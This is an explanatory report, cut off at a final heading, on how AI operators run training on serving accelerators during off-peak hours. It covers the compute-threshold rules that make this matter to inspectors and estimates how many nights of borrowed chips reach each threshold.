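# Running AI training in the off-peak hours of serving fleets, and whether the combined power load hides it

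## What off-peak backfilling is and what an inspector has to decide

Off-peak backfilling means using an AI service's chips for other work during the hours when few people use the service. The chips are accelerators, processors such as GPUs and Google's TPUs that do the arithmetic of AI models. By day, most of them do serving, also called inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. When requests fall off at night, the operator (the party that runs the site and controls its chips and software) can switch some of the chips to a training run. A training run makes a model by using data to repeatedly adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The operator can also use the chips for batch jobs, such as translating a large archive, which can run at any hour because no user is waiting for the result.

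The spare chips exist because an operator needs enough accelerators for the daily peak and still has them all in the trough, the hours of lowest demand. Users expect answers within seconds, so the operator cannot hold the afternoon's requests until three in the morning. A hypothetical service that needs 10,000 accelerators in the afternoon and 4,000 before dawn would have 6,000 idle at the bottom of the trough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the 2025 cost of sixteen Nvidia H100 accelerators at about $500,000. At that price, the idle 6,000 are worth nearly $190 million. Companies that both serve and train models therefore commonly run training jobs on the idle chips. The chips have to return to serving in the morning,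 which favours jobs that can stop at short notice and resume later from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a run's state.

### Why training has a rhythm and serving does not

Training and serving can use the same chips in the same building, but the timing of the work differs. In synchronous training, many accelerators work on one model at the same time. Each computes how the weights should change based on its own slice of the data. Then all of them exchange results and combine them into one common update before any starts the next step. Computing draws more power than exchanging results, and the chips switch between the two together, so the power draw of the whole run rises and falls about once a second.

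*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this load with a cycle that repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. The computing phase takes up 55 to 80 percent of each cycle, and power drops by roughly 30 percent of its peak during the exchange. The timing varies because every step waits for the slowest chip. One overheating processor or congested network link slows the whole run, for anywhere from seconds to hours.

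Serving proceeds in steps too. At each step the model produces one more token (a word or part of a word) for every request in its current batch. But the serving software adds new requests and drops finished ones at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing. New prompts also arrive at random moments, and each brings a short burst of heavy computing. A large service runs many separate copies of its model, and the copies are not synchronized. Independent fluctuations add up only as the square root of their number, so the combined load of a hundred copies fluctuates about ten times as much as that of one copy, whereas a hundred groups of chips in lockstep fluctuate a hundred times as much as one group.

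This contrast is the physical reason to think that a power meter could distinguish training from serving, and in simulations it usually can. However, Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real multi-chip facility. They chose the strength of the serving fluctuations themselves and deliberately set it high. Some work other than training also follows the kind of repeating schedule that produces the rhythm.

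### The rules that count training

A company breaks no rule by running training on its own idle chips. An outsider would want to check only if some rule treats training differently from serving, or attaches consequences to the size of a training run. Such rules measure size by the run's total compute, which is the number of FLOP it performs from start to finish. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

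Regulators use compute as a stand-in for a model's abilities. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit training by the abilities themselves, but that nobody can confidently predict those before the model exists. The number of operations can be counted in advance. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that the hardware is physical, expensive and concentrated in few hands, which makes it easier to monitor than data or algorithms. However, a fixed compute limit becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run one ninth the size could reach the same level after two years.

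From October 2023 until January 2025, when Executive Order 14110 was rescinded, the order required developers in the United States to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). Congress has not replaced the order with a statute. In early December 2026, Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted three serious bills on frontier AI, all still proposals (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

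Two laws with compute thresholds are in force in December 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so counts as a systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, following the consolidated law of July 2026). The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, a timeline with updates to October 2026). The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the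 threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

The other law is California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (full text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers of such models must publish a transparency report when they release one and report critical safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York and Illinois have passed related laws that take effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026; Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

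The European and Californian laws attach duties to the model and its developer. Neither law forbids a large training run or provides for a power meter at a data centre. California's statute touches on the inspector's problem in one place, where it requires the state's Department of Technology to consider, in its annual review of the definition of a frontier model, whether outsiders could verify that a given model meets that definition.

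Proposals for international agreements go much further. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and anyone could train freely below 10^22 FLOP. Models that predate the treaty could stay in service, but the treaty would ban further training of them from 10^23 FLOP upward. It defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, which includes fine-tuning but not prompting. Because the treaty would restrict new training while letting old models keep serving, its monitors would have to distinguish training from serving on the same chips.

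Other draft agreements set different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed agreements, four of which set a threshold, with bans starting between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists figures from 10^21 to 10^25 among earlier proposals. No government has adopted any of these agreements, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for theirs does not exist. Having an inspector meter a site's power supply is therefore still only a proposal.

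| Total compute | Who draws a line there | Time on one H100 at full rated speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Scher and colleagues: approval and monitoring begin | 4 months |
| 10^23 FLOP | Scher and colleagues: ban on further training of older models; lapsed US order: reports on biological-sequence models | 3 years |
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues: ban on all training runs | 32 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, in force: presumption of systemic risk | 320 years |
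| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53, in force: definition of a frontier model; lapsed US order: general reporting line | 3,200 years |

The compute thresholds are far enough apart to matter for real training runs. Rahman gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and an estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5. The draft treaty would have forbidden both runs, but neither reaches the threshold in the old American order.

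### Three questions

Suppose some such rule applies and an inspector, the outside party that checks what the operator runs, arrives at a known site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that the operator's declared uses comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared ones. For a site that backfills at night, the inspector has to decide whether training ran, how much of it ran, and whether it was permitted.

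To decide whether training ran, an inspector has to work out what kind of work the chips were doing. A high load at four in the morning is not enough, because a large batch job on a finished model can keep the accelerators just as busy. The inspector needs a signal that differs between training and inference, such as the rhythm of the load. Experts disagree about how well inspectors can tell the two apart. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the split of compute between training and inference among the things that inspectors could verify today or in the near future. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that classifying work from power use alone was "likely difficult". They differ partly because the board's options include audits that need some access and trust, while Scher and Thiergart assume a well-resourced state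 that is trying to cheat.

An inspector can make progress on estimating how much training ran without identifying individual jobs. In the scheme that Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the inspector verifies the entries, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. This gives an upper bound on how much training could have taken place unseen.

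An inspector usually needs the total compute for one run, which may differ from the total for one night or one site. The European threshold refers to cumulative compute, and California's includes later modifications. If a run stops every morning and resumes from its checkpoint every evening, the compute from every night counts toward one total. Twenty unrelated small runs are counted separately, so together they can exceed a limit that none of them comes near. A run can also be spread over several sites, and then the compute at any one site understates its total. This is expensive but possible. In Rahman's model, reaching 10^25 FLOP over slow connections between many small sites costs about three times as much as doing it at one site.

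Whether the training was permitted depends on the rule, the declared work (what the operator says the site is running) and any approvals, so an inspector cannot determine it from sensor readings alone. Under the draft treaty, for example, training a new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP is lawful only if the inspectors approved it in writing, and the power curve would look the same with or without that approval.

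Finding backfilling therefore does not by itself prove wrongdoing. One would expect a well-run company with expensive chips to keep its power load high through the night. Even a power pattern that unmistakably comes from training shows wrongdoing only where a rule or a declaration excludes training.

### Two sites

The weight of these questions depends on what the site may do, and two imaginary sites show the range.

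The serving-only site is limited to answering users' requests and running batch jobs on finished models, as its operator has declared. Kimpson and colleagues set up their test this way, comparing a declared serving load with a training run in its place. Any training at this site is a breach, and the amount determines only how serious the breach is. The inspector can err by missing a small run that occupied a few chips for a few nights, or by accusing an honest operator whose batch job happened to draw power in a regular pattern.

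The capped site may train, provided that each run stays below a limit. Under the draft treaty's numbers, approved runs could use up to 10^24 FLOP. The operator backfills openly, so the inspector expects to find training in the off-peak hours. The inspector doesn't know how large each run was, and in particular whether a dozen modest jobs in the register were separate jobs or parts of one large run.

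Suppose a meter picks up a clear training rhythm between one and five in the morning. The inspector would ask for an explanation the same day at the serving-only site, but at the capped site they would look up the entry for that night and check whether the chip count and hours match it.

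## How shared fleets move accelerators from serving to training and back

A register entry for last night's training is believable only if the site could free as many accelerators as the entry claims when serving demand fell, and return them before demand rose again. Operators who share a fleet this way follow a daily routine, and several have published theirs.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, developed an early design. *Aryl* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the scheduler, which is better known as Lyra. ByteDance kept separate clusters (groups of servers managed as one pool) for training and serving. In a serving cluster of about 4,000 GPUs, the share of GPUs with at least one job approached 95 percent at the peak but averaged only 65 percent. Li and colleagues report that it stayed below 40 percent for long periods, although their peak-to-trough ratio of 2.2 would put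 the low point of an ordinary day nearer 43 percent. Meanwhile, new training jobs waited more than 3,000 seconds on average for GPUs, and 5 percent of them waited almost three hours or longer.

Lyra lends whole servers from the serving cluster to the training cluster. The serving side alone decides how many to lend and when to take them back, so lending should not slow down users' requests. The training side chooses which servers to return. A job spread over two servers stops if either is returned, so Lyra looks for the set whose return would interrupt the fewest jobs.

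Li and colleagues simulated the design using 15 days of records from 3,544 training GPUs and 4,160 serving GPUs. Lending alone cut the average wait from 3,072 to 2,204 seconds. When they also let some jobs grow and shrink as GPUs came and went, the wait fell to 2,008 seconds and the share of GPUs in use across both clusters rose from 52 to 66 percent. With lending alone, Lyra's method of choosing which servers to return caused about 12 interruptions per 100 submitted jobs, compared with 21 when the simulator chose them at random.

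### One daily cycle at Runway

Runway, which makes video-generation models, runs a system of this kind today. *Borrowing the Night*, by its engineers Dorsey and Kafonek (2026), describes how it works. Most of the demand comes during North American working hours. It peaks at around 9 a.m. Eastern time and is lowest at around 8 p.m., at less than half the peak. ByteDance's demand peaked at night and was lowest before dawn. The timing of the trough depends on where users live and what they use the service for, so an inspector can't assume that it falls in the early morning at the site.

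The cycle starts when Runway's controller, the program that assigns GPUs, forecasts demand from the number of requests each model received in each minute of the past seven days. It sorts those minutes into five time windows, each with its own schedule: weekday daytime, a weekday peak from 8:30 a.m. to 12:30 p.m., weekday night, weekend day and weekend night. Staff can raise the forecast by hand before a launch or a competition.

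The controller then works out how many GPUs serving needs in each window. Serving needs more GPUs than the average demand requires, because requests come in bursts and the queue from a burst takes time to clear. Let ρ be the fraction of the pool's capacity that average demand uses. In the standard queueing model, the expected wait is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ). Raising ρ from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the wait, and at 0.98 the wait is five times as long as at 0.90.

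A common rule of thumb sets the number of GPUs at a + β√a, where a is the number that average demand would keep busy and β is a safety factor. With β = 2, a service that keeps 100 GPUs busy needs 120, a margin of 20 percent, while one that keeps 10,000 busy needs 10,200, a margin of 2 percent. Large fleets can therefore lend a larger share of their chips. The rule assumes that requests arrive independently, and real traffic can be much burstier. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-minute stretch in a day of Microsoft traffic in which the busiest second had 4.2 times the average load.

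Runway's controller adds GPUs one at a time, each to the model whose queue needs it most, and checks the allocation by replaying recorded traffic in a simulation. It stops adding GPUs when 98 percent of requests to every model would meet their latency target, even in the worst of several replays.

Serving can give up the GPUs above that number. They move as whole nodes, each of which is one server with several accelerators. Staff or software first drain the node, which means it takes no new work and its current work ends. Runway keeps production and research in separate clusters, so its cloud provider then has to take the node down in one cluster and set it up again in the other, which takes 20 to 60 minutes. Because moves are slow, the controller makes them before demand is expected to change, and the schedule has only a few windows.

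On the research side, Runway keeps a fixed set of nodes that the controller never moves. Work stays there if a team has reserved GPUs for it. Nodes that arrive from production are labeled temporary, and jobs from a shared queue go to them first. These jobs are preemptible, meaning the operator can stop them at short notice. In an earlier post, *No Idle GPUs*, Kafonek and Dorsey (2026) explain that anyone who submits a job to the shared queue has to accept interruption. They recommend saving checkpoints often and writing the job so that it can restart from one.

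The nodes have to return to serving before demand rises again. The scheduler evicts the jobs on the temporary nodes, starting with the lowest priority and, within each priority level, the shortest time running. Runway then drains each node and deletes any job still on it, even a long training job whose owner has protected it from interruption. The evicted jobs go back into the queue. Finally, the provider rebuilds the node on the production side. For a node to be ready at 8:30 a.m., the move has to start between 7:30 and 8:10, and eviction takes additional time. Within the research cluster, Kafonek and Dorsey put the time from starting an eviction to running the next job at 20 to 30 minutes.

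The engineers say the system gives research more GPUs overnight and shortens queues for users. They don't publish how many GPU-hours research gains, but they mention a night when production released an entire block of machines. The company has a clear financial motive, since Kafonek and Dorsey estimate that 30 idle nodes can waste tens of thousands of dollars a day.

### How other companies fill the trough

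DeepSeek described a similar practice in 2025, in a statement reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. The company uses all its nodes to serve users during the daytime peak and moves some of them to research and training at night. Over one 24-hour period, serving occupied 278 nodes at its peak and 226.75 on average. If all the nodes that left serving went to research and training, that work used an average of about 51 nodes, or 18 percent of the fleet. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the models processed 608 billion input tokens and produced 168 billion output tokens that day, so DeepSeek was already doing this with a large commercial service. In the statement, DeepSeek did not specify what kind of training ran at night.

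Microsoft and Tencent have published systems that fill spare capacity with inference. *Serving Models, Fast and Slow* (Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studied a week of Microsoft's traffic from November 2024. Interactive requests followed a daily cycle, while batch requests arrived at a steady rate all week. At times, Microsoft rented out the capacity of a quarter of its running model copies in a region to outside customers, who pay less and accept that Microsoft may take the capacity back.

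Jaiswal and colleagues propose SageServe, a system that forecasts demand every hour. It takes the highest load expected in the coming hour and adds a buffer equal to 10 percent of the past hour's batch load. Batch requests fill the gaps between interactive ones. In simulations with Microsoft's traffic, SageServe needed up to 25 percent fewer GPU-hours than the baseline methods. The remaining capacity goes to outside customers for inference, so the paper documents a large drop in demand but no training during it.

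Tencent's system, Valve, runs batch inference on the GPUs that serve users when they are not handling user requests. *Valve* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system has run in production for more than three months on 8,054 GPUs. Batch work occupied the GPUs for an additional 34.6 percent of the time and produced as much output as 2,170 dedicated GPUs would have, or 27 percent of the fleet. The 27 percent is probably lower than the 34.6 percent because a batch job has less memory on a shared GPU and runs more slowly there. Users waited less than 5 percent longer for the first token of an answer.

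A fleet like Tencent's may have little spare capacity for training at night, because batch inference competes for the same idle hours. An inspector who knows how much user demand varies over the day still has to ask what else the operator runs when demand is low.

### What limits the lending

The time it takes to hand over a chip varies enormously between these systems, depending on what has to move.

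| Account | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Tencent | A batch job pauses and a user's request takes over the GPU | Under 1 millisecond |
| Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ModelLess*, Ant Group | A sleeping model returns from the server's main memory | About 4 seconds |
| Jaiswal and colleagues, Microsoft | A running copy of a model returns from outside customers | About 1 minute |
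| Jaiswal and colleagues, Microsoft | A server loads a different model from storage in the same region | About 10 minutes |
| Dorsey and Kafonek, Runway | A node moves between separate clusters | 20 to 60 minutes |
| Jaiswal and colleagues, Microsoft | A server loads a model from another region | About 2 hours |

These times matter because users expect a quick answer even after a quiet spell. Shi and colleagues replayed a week of requests to 1,100 GPUs that serve rarely used models at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. They calculated how much GPU time the company could lend without breaking a fairly loose latency promise. If a model could return in 5 seconds, 48 percent of the time was available. This share was 42 percent at 60 seconds and 8 percent at 240 seconds, which is about how long a large model takes to start from disk. If the company used the same rule for every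 model and lent a GPU after one minute without requests, 38 percent was available. These figures are upper limits because the calculation assumes endless demand from borrowers and ignores the difficulty of fitting jobs onto scattered GPUs.

Most idle periods at Ant are short, but most of the idle GPU time falls in periods of an hour or longer. A user's request can end any idle period without warning. An operator with a large, predictable trough in demand, such as Runway, can tolerate slower handovers because it starts them before users return.

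Keeping research and production separate also slows the handover. Runway could avoid the physical move by putting both in one cluster, but it keeps them apart so that a faulty research job can't take down the service for customers and researchers can try new drivers without risking production. Lyra takes a middle course and lends whole servers within one data centre, so a training job never shares a server with users' requests.

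The chips and the network also have to suit training. ByteDance served its models on Nvidia T4 GPUs, which have much less memory than the V100s in its training cluster, and only 21 percent of training jobs could run on any type of GPU. The problem is smaller when a company uses the same powerful chips for both serving and training. DeepSeek served its models on H800 GPUs, which are strong enough for large training runs. But serving clusters are often in different buildings from the training cluster and connected to it by links of 10 to 200 gigabits per second, according to Gao and colleagues. They found that transferring a model's weights between clusters took up to 145 seconds even over a 400-gigabit network. If a training run had to exchange results over such links at every step, its GPUs would be idle most of the time.

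### Which jobs suit borrowed chips

Batch inference is the easiest case. Each request is independent, so an eviction loses at most the answers in progress, and the deadline may be a day away. The server can avoid even that loss by saving unfinished answers and continuing them later. In a test on an eight-GPU server, Shi and colleagues got 22 percent more output this way than by restarting the evicted answers, though they ran each method only once, for four hours.

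Small experiments also fit in off-peak hours, because many finish within a single night. In the ByteDance records, the median training job finished about 13 minutes after submission, including waiting time. The average was 4.6 hours, because a few jobs ran for days. Runway also uses its shared queue for experiments and for evaluations of finished models.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, can share a chip with serving. The usual method for this is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights frozen. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA trains two smaller matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by k), and the model then uses W + BA. If d and k are both 8,192 and r is 16, B and A together hold about 262,000 numbers, compared with 67 million in W, so there is little to save or move when the job stops.

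Chen, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) built DeltaServe, a system that adds training examples to the batch of users' prompts whenever it predicts that users will still get their answers in time. This works because the forward pass, the first step of training, in which the model processes an example's text, is almost the same computation as reading a prompt. The backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, runs as a separate process and gives way to users' requests after each layer of the model.

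Chen and colleagues tested DeltaServe with traffic from a coding assistant run by the software company Nutanix. On average, this traffic left about 40 percent of the assistant's GPU capacity unused. DeltaServe met every latency target and did 39 percent more fine-tuning than a setup that split the same hardware between serving and fine-tuning. This kind of fine-tuning doesn't need hours of low traffic, and every node keeps serving while it runs. It still counts as training under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so it would be a breach at a serving-only site.

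Rollout, the part of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts tasks, is the most important case for large developers. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Rollout is inference, so an operator can run it on the serving fleet and keep the weight updates on a dedicated training cluster. In tests by Gao and colleagues, with models that worked through tasks in many steps, rollout took more than 70 percent of the total time.

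Gao and colleagues, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, built such a system. They replayed a day of real requests on eight GPUs with a small model and found that serving used only 18.9 percent of the computing capacity. The test used one model on powerful hardware, so it is weak evidence about the average fleet. Their system ran rollouts in the unused capacity of 16 to 64 serving GPUs. Training went 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as on a fixed set of training GPUs, and serving still met its latency targets. Much of that gain presumably comes from having more GPUs.

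Several developers already run rollouts on chips they may lose at any moment. *PEARL* (2026), a paper on scheduling this kind of training, lists DeepSeek and ByteDance's Seed team as users of preemptible GPUs and says that Kimi and Prime Intellect expand onto idle nodes. An inspector would find only inference on the borrowed chips, although the work is part of a training run.

DeepSeek's scheduler can stop any task on its cluster at any time, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on that model. The software that runs rollouts therefore records every token as the model produces it, saves the intermediate results when it is interrupted, and later continues from the same point. Restarting from scratch would waste work and bias the training. Long answers are more likely to be interrupted than short ones, so the surviving answers would be too short on average, and the model would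 learn to write shorter answers.

An eviction can lose more work when a model is partway through a long task with software tools. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) reports that an eviction used to destroy the program that steered the task, sometimes after substantial progress, while the files and tools it had been using survived. Since DeepSeek-V4.1, the company has run that program on machines outside the preemptible pool, so the GPU job can reconnect and continue. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its training jobs can respond promptly to a stop signal without losing progress.

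### What a large synchronous run loses

A large synchronous run is a much worse fit, because every step needs every chip. If one node leaves, the others must wait until the operator replaces it or restarts the run with fewer chips. The useful time in a borrowed window is its length minus the time spent starting the run, clearing the chips, and doing any work after the last checkpoint, which is lost.

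At Runway's handover times, moving a group of nodes from serving to training and back takes between 40 minutes and two hours in total, which is 8 to 25 percent of the window if serving can spare them for eight hours. If the training run saves a checkpoint every hour and stops without warning, it also loses half an hour of work on average. An operator who knows when the morning peak comes can avoid most of that loss by saving a checkpoint just before the eviction. In Lyra's test on 64 GPUs, which had no slow move between clusters, the handover interrupted about 9 percent of jobs, and each interrupted job lost 63 seconds on average. Some of ByteDance's jobs didn't save checkpoints at all, so they had to start again from the beginning after an eviction.

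Scattered idle moments are nearly useless for a training run that needs many GPUs at once. At Ant Group, with a one-minute threshold, half of the idle periods lasted about a minute or less, and the owner of a GPU called it back about 99 times a day. Each GPU was idle 48 percent of the time. At that rate, ten GPUs belonging to different services with independent traffic would all be free at once less than a thousandth of the time. Tencent had the same problem on a smaller scale with batch jobs that need several GPUs in step. Its Valve system places such a job only on GPUs whose busy periods overlap by at least 95 percent.

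A training run can also keep a fixed set of chips and add borrowed ones at night. Lyra does this with what Li and colleagues call elastic jobs, which made up only about 5 percent of ByteDance's jobs but used 36 percent of its training resources. Adding chips usually means processing more examples in each step, which can make a model learn less well unless engineers adjust other settings. Li and colleagues therefore let jobs add chips only within limits, and only for models known to tolerate it.

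None of these sources reports that a company has pretrained a frontier model on chips borrowed from serving. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Runway runs pretraining jobs that last several weeks, but it treats large ones as important work for its reserved queues, separate from the jobs that the scheduler evicts first. DeepSeek's 2025 statement mentions only "research and training", and the DeepSeek-V4 report doesn't say that pretraining used serving nodes.

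The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that nobody does this, since companies seldom publish the timetables of their largest runs. The engineering obstacles are also smaller than the example of Ant Group suggests. If serving demand falls at the same time every day, a run can use the same group of nodes for hours, and the operator knows well in advance when it must stop. The operator would have to restart the run every day and wait much longer for it to finish, because a run that gets eight hours a day takes at least three times as long as one that never stops.

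## Estimating how much training the off-peak hours can hold

A run confined to the trough takes longer than one that never stops, and an inspector can estimate how much longer before reading any meter. The calculation has four inputs:

compute per night = chips lent × peak FLOP per second × fraction of peak achieved × useful seconds

Developers can use the same product to estimate the size of their own runs. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) writes it as C = N·L·H·U, for N chips that run for L seconds, each with a peak of H FLOP per second and a utilisation of U. In a backfilled fleet the number of chips changes every evening and morning, so developers would apply the formula separately to each period with a constant number of chips and add the results.

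Take an example site with 50,000 accelerators of the H100 class. Serving needs 30,000 of them at night, so the operator lends 20,000 to a training run for nine useful hours. Each chip has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second and achieves 40 percent of it. One night then holds

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 32,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

At that rate, a run reaches 10^24 FLOP (the draft treaty's ban threshold) in about 4 nights, 10^25 (the European threshold) in about 39 and 10^26 (the Californian threshold) in about 386. If all 50,000 chips trained around the clock, 10^26 would take only 58 days. Nightly training uses 180,000 chip-hours, or 15 percent of the site's daily 1.2 million.

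### Where the inspector gets each number

The operator's register should show how many chips it lent. As a check, the inspector can use the site's power supply to calculate the most chips it could run. Koopmanschap and Barten put the draw of 10,000 H100-class chips at about 10 megawatts, or 1 kilowatt per chip. *Estimation*, which documents the research group Epoch AI's database of AI models, uses a method that gives almost 1.4 kilowatts. It multiplies the chip's maximum power of 700 watts by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other building loads. A 50-megawatt supply could therefore run between 36,000 and 50,000 such chips. The inspector also needs traffic records, because how many chips can be spared from serving depends on how far demand falls.

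The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. According to a footnote in an earlier data sheet from NVIDIA (2024), such figures are for calculations with sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips weights that equal zero, and the speed without it is half as high. Ordinary training doesn't use the shortcut, so the right figure is about 989 trillion FLOP per second, or roughly 10^15.

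The peak also depends on the number format, because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists peaks for the A100, the H100's predecessor, from 19.5 trillion operations per second with 32-bit numbers to 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. On the H100, 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as 16-bit. The European Commission counts operations in all formats equally, so an operator who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit could double a run's official compute per night without adding chips.

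No chip reaches its peak speed in a real run, because it spends part of the time waiting for data or for other chips. Scher and Thiergart call the fraction of peak speed it achieves "hardware FLOP utilization". According to Epoch AI, this is typically 30 to 50 percent in large distributed runs. An inspector without access to the chips has to assume a range like this. At the example site, 10^25 FLOP takes 51 nights at 30 percent and 31 nights at 50 percent.

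To set a limit that no operator could beat, the inspector would have to assume that the chips run at full peak throughput. Kimpson and colleagues assume this when they calculate how much hidden work could fit into a machine's free time. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes 15 nights with 16-bit numbers and 8 nights with 8-bit numbers. These figures are useful as safe limits, but they are poor forecasts of how long the training would take.

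DeepSeek-V3's training figures provide a check on the 40 percent. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, because each parameter takes two operations when the model processes a token and four more to work out how the weights should change. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Each chip therefore averaged 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The 4 × 10^14 assumed for the example site is slightly optimistic but realistic.

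The useful training time each night is the length of the trough minus the time lost in handovers. At the handover speeds that Dorsey and Kafonek report for Runway, 9 useful hours require a trough of up to 11 hours. If the trough lasts only 9 hours, 7 to 8.3 useful hours remain, and 10^25 FLOP takes 42 to 50 nights instead of 39.

### Larger fleets and newer chips

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any of them halves the number of nights. The table applies it to several variants of the example site and to DeepSeek's fleet. All the variants assume 40 percent of peak, and all but the one in the second row assume nine useful hours.

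| Site | FLOP per night | Nights to 10^24 | Nights to 10^25 | Nights to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example site: 20,000 H100-class chips lent | 2.6 × 10^23 | 4 | 39 | 386 |
| Same, with two of the nine hours lost in handovers | 2.0 × 10^23 | 5 | 50 | 496 |
| Fleet ten times larger: 200,000 chips lent | 2.6 × 10^24 | Under 1 | 4 | 39 |
| 20,000 Blackwell chips lent, 16-bit | 6.5 × 10^23 | 2 | 15 | 154 |
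| 20,000 Rubin chips lent, 16-bit | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1 | 10 | 96 |
| 20,000 Rubin chips lent, 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^24 | Under 1 | 2 | 22 |
| DeepSeek's serving fleet, February 2025 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 82 | 820 | 8,200 |

The row for the larger fleet assumes that 200,000 chips can work on one run as efficiently as 20,000 can. That is optimistic, because larger runs have more breakdowns and a fleet of that size may be spread across several sites.

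Blackwell and Rubin are the two generations of Nvidia chips after the H100. The specification sheet *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* lists 180 × 10^15 FLOP per second for a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at 16 bits without sparsity, or 2.5 × 10^15 per chip. For one Rubin chip, Nvidia lists 4 × 10^15 at 16 bits and 17.5 × 10^15 at 8 bits, also without sparsity.

The 8-bit row probably overestimates training speed. Much of DeepSeek-V3's training used an 8-bit format, but its chips averaged only 17 percent of the H100's 8-bit peak. At 17 percent of peak, the Rubin site would need 51 nights for 10^26 FLOP.

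Newer chips also draw more power. NVIDIA fits 40,000 Rubin chips into 100 megawatts, or 2.5 kilowatts each. An operator who replaces H100s with Rubins can run fewer chips on the same power supply, so total 16-bit compute rises by a factor of about 1.6 to 2.2, even though each chip has about 4 times as much.

### A check against DeepSeek's fleet

By the figures in the DeepSeek statement that Atlas Cloud reproduces, serving left an average of 51.25 of its 278 nodes free over one day in February 2025. Each node has eight chips, so the free nodes provided

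51.25 × 8 × 24 = 9,840 chip-hours a day.

Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours in all, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. That is 57 days of work on the company's training cluster of 2,048 chips. Using only the chips that serving released, the run would have taken about 280 days, roughly five times as long, even though the serving fleet was slightly larger than the training cluster, at 2,224 chips.

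Even 280 days is optimistic, because it assumes that every released node went to this one run and lost no time in handovers. A run with a fixed number of chips also can't use the whole trough, because some chips are free for only an hour or two. If the number of free chips rises linearly to its maximum and then falls linearly, a fixed-size run can use at most half of the free chip-hours. It would then take 560 days unless it could grow and shrink during the night. However, 280 days would be too long if DeepSeek had other chips that never served users and could join the run.

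The example site lends 15 percent of its chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's 18 percent. It reaches the thresholds about 20 times as fast, mainly because it has 22 times as many chips.

### Which fleets can pass which threshold

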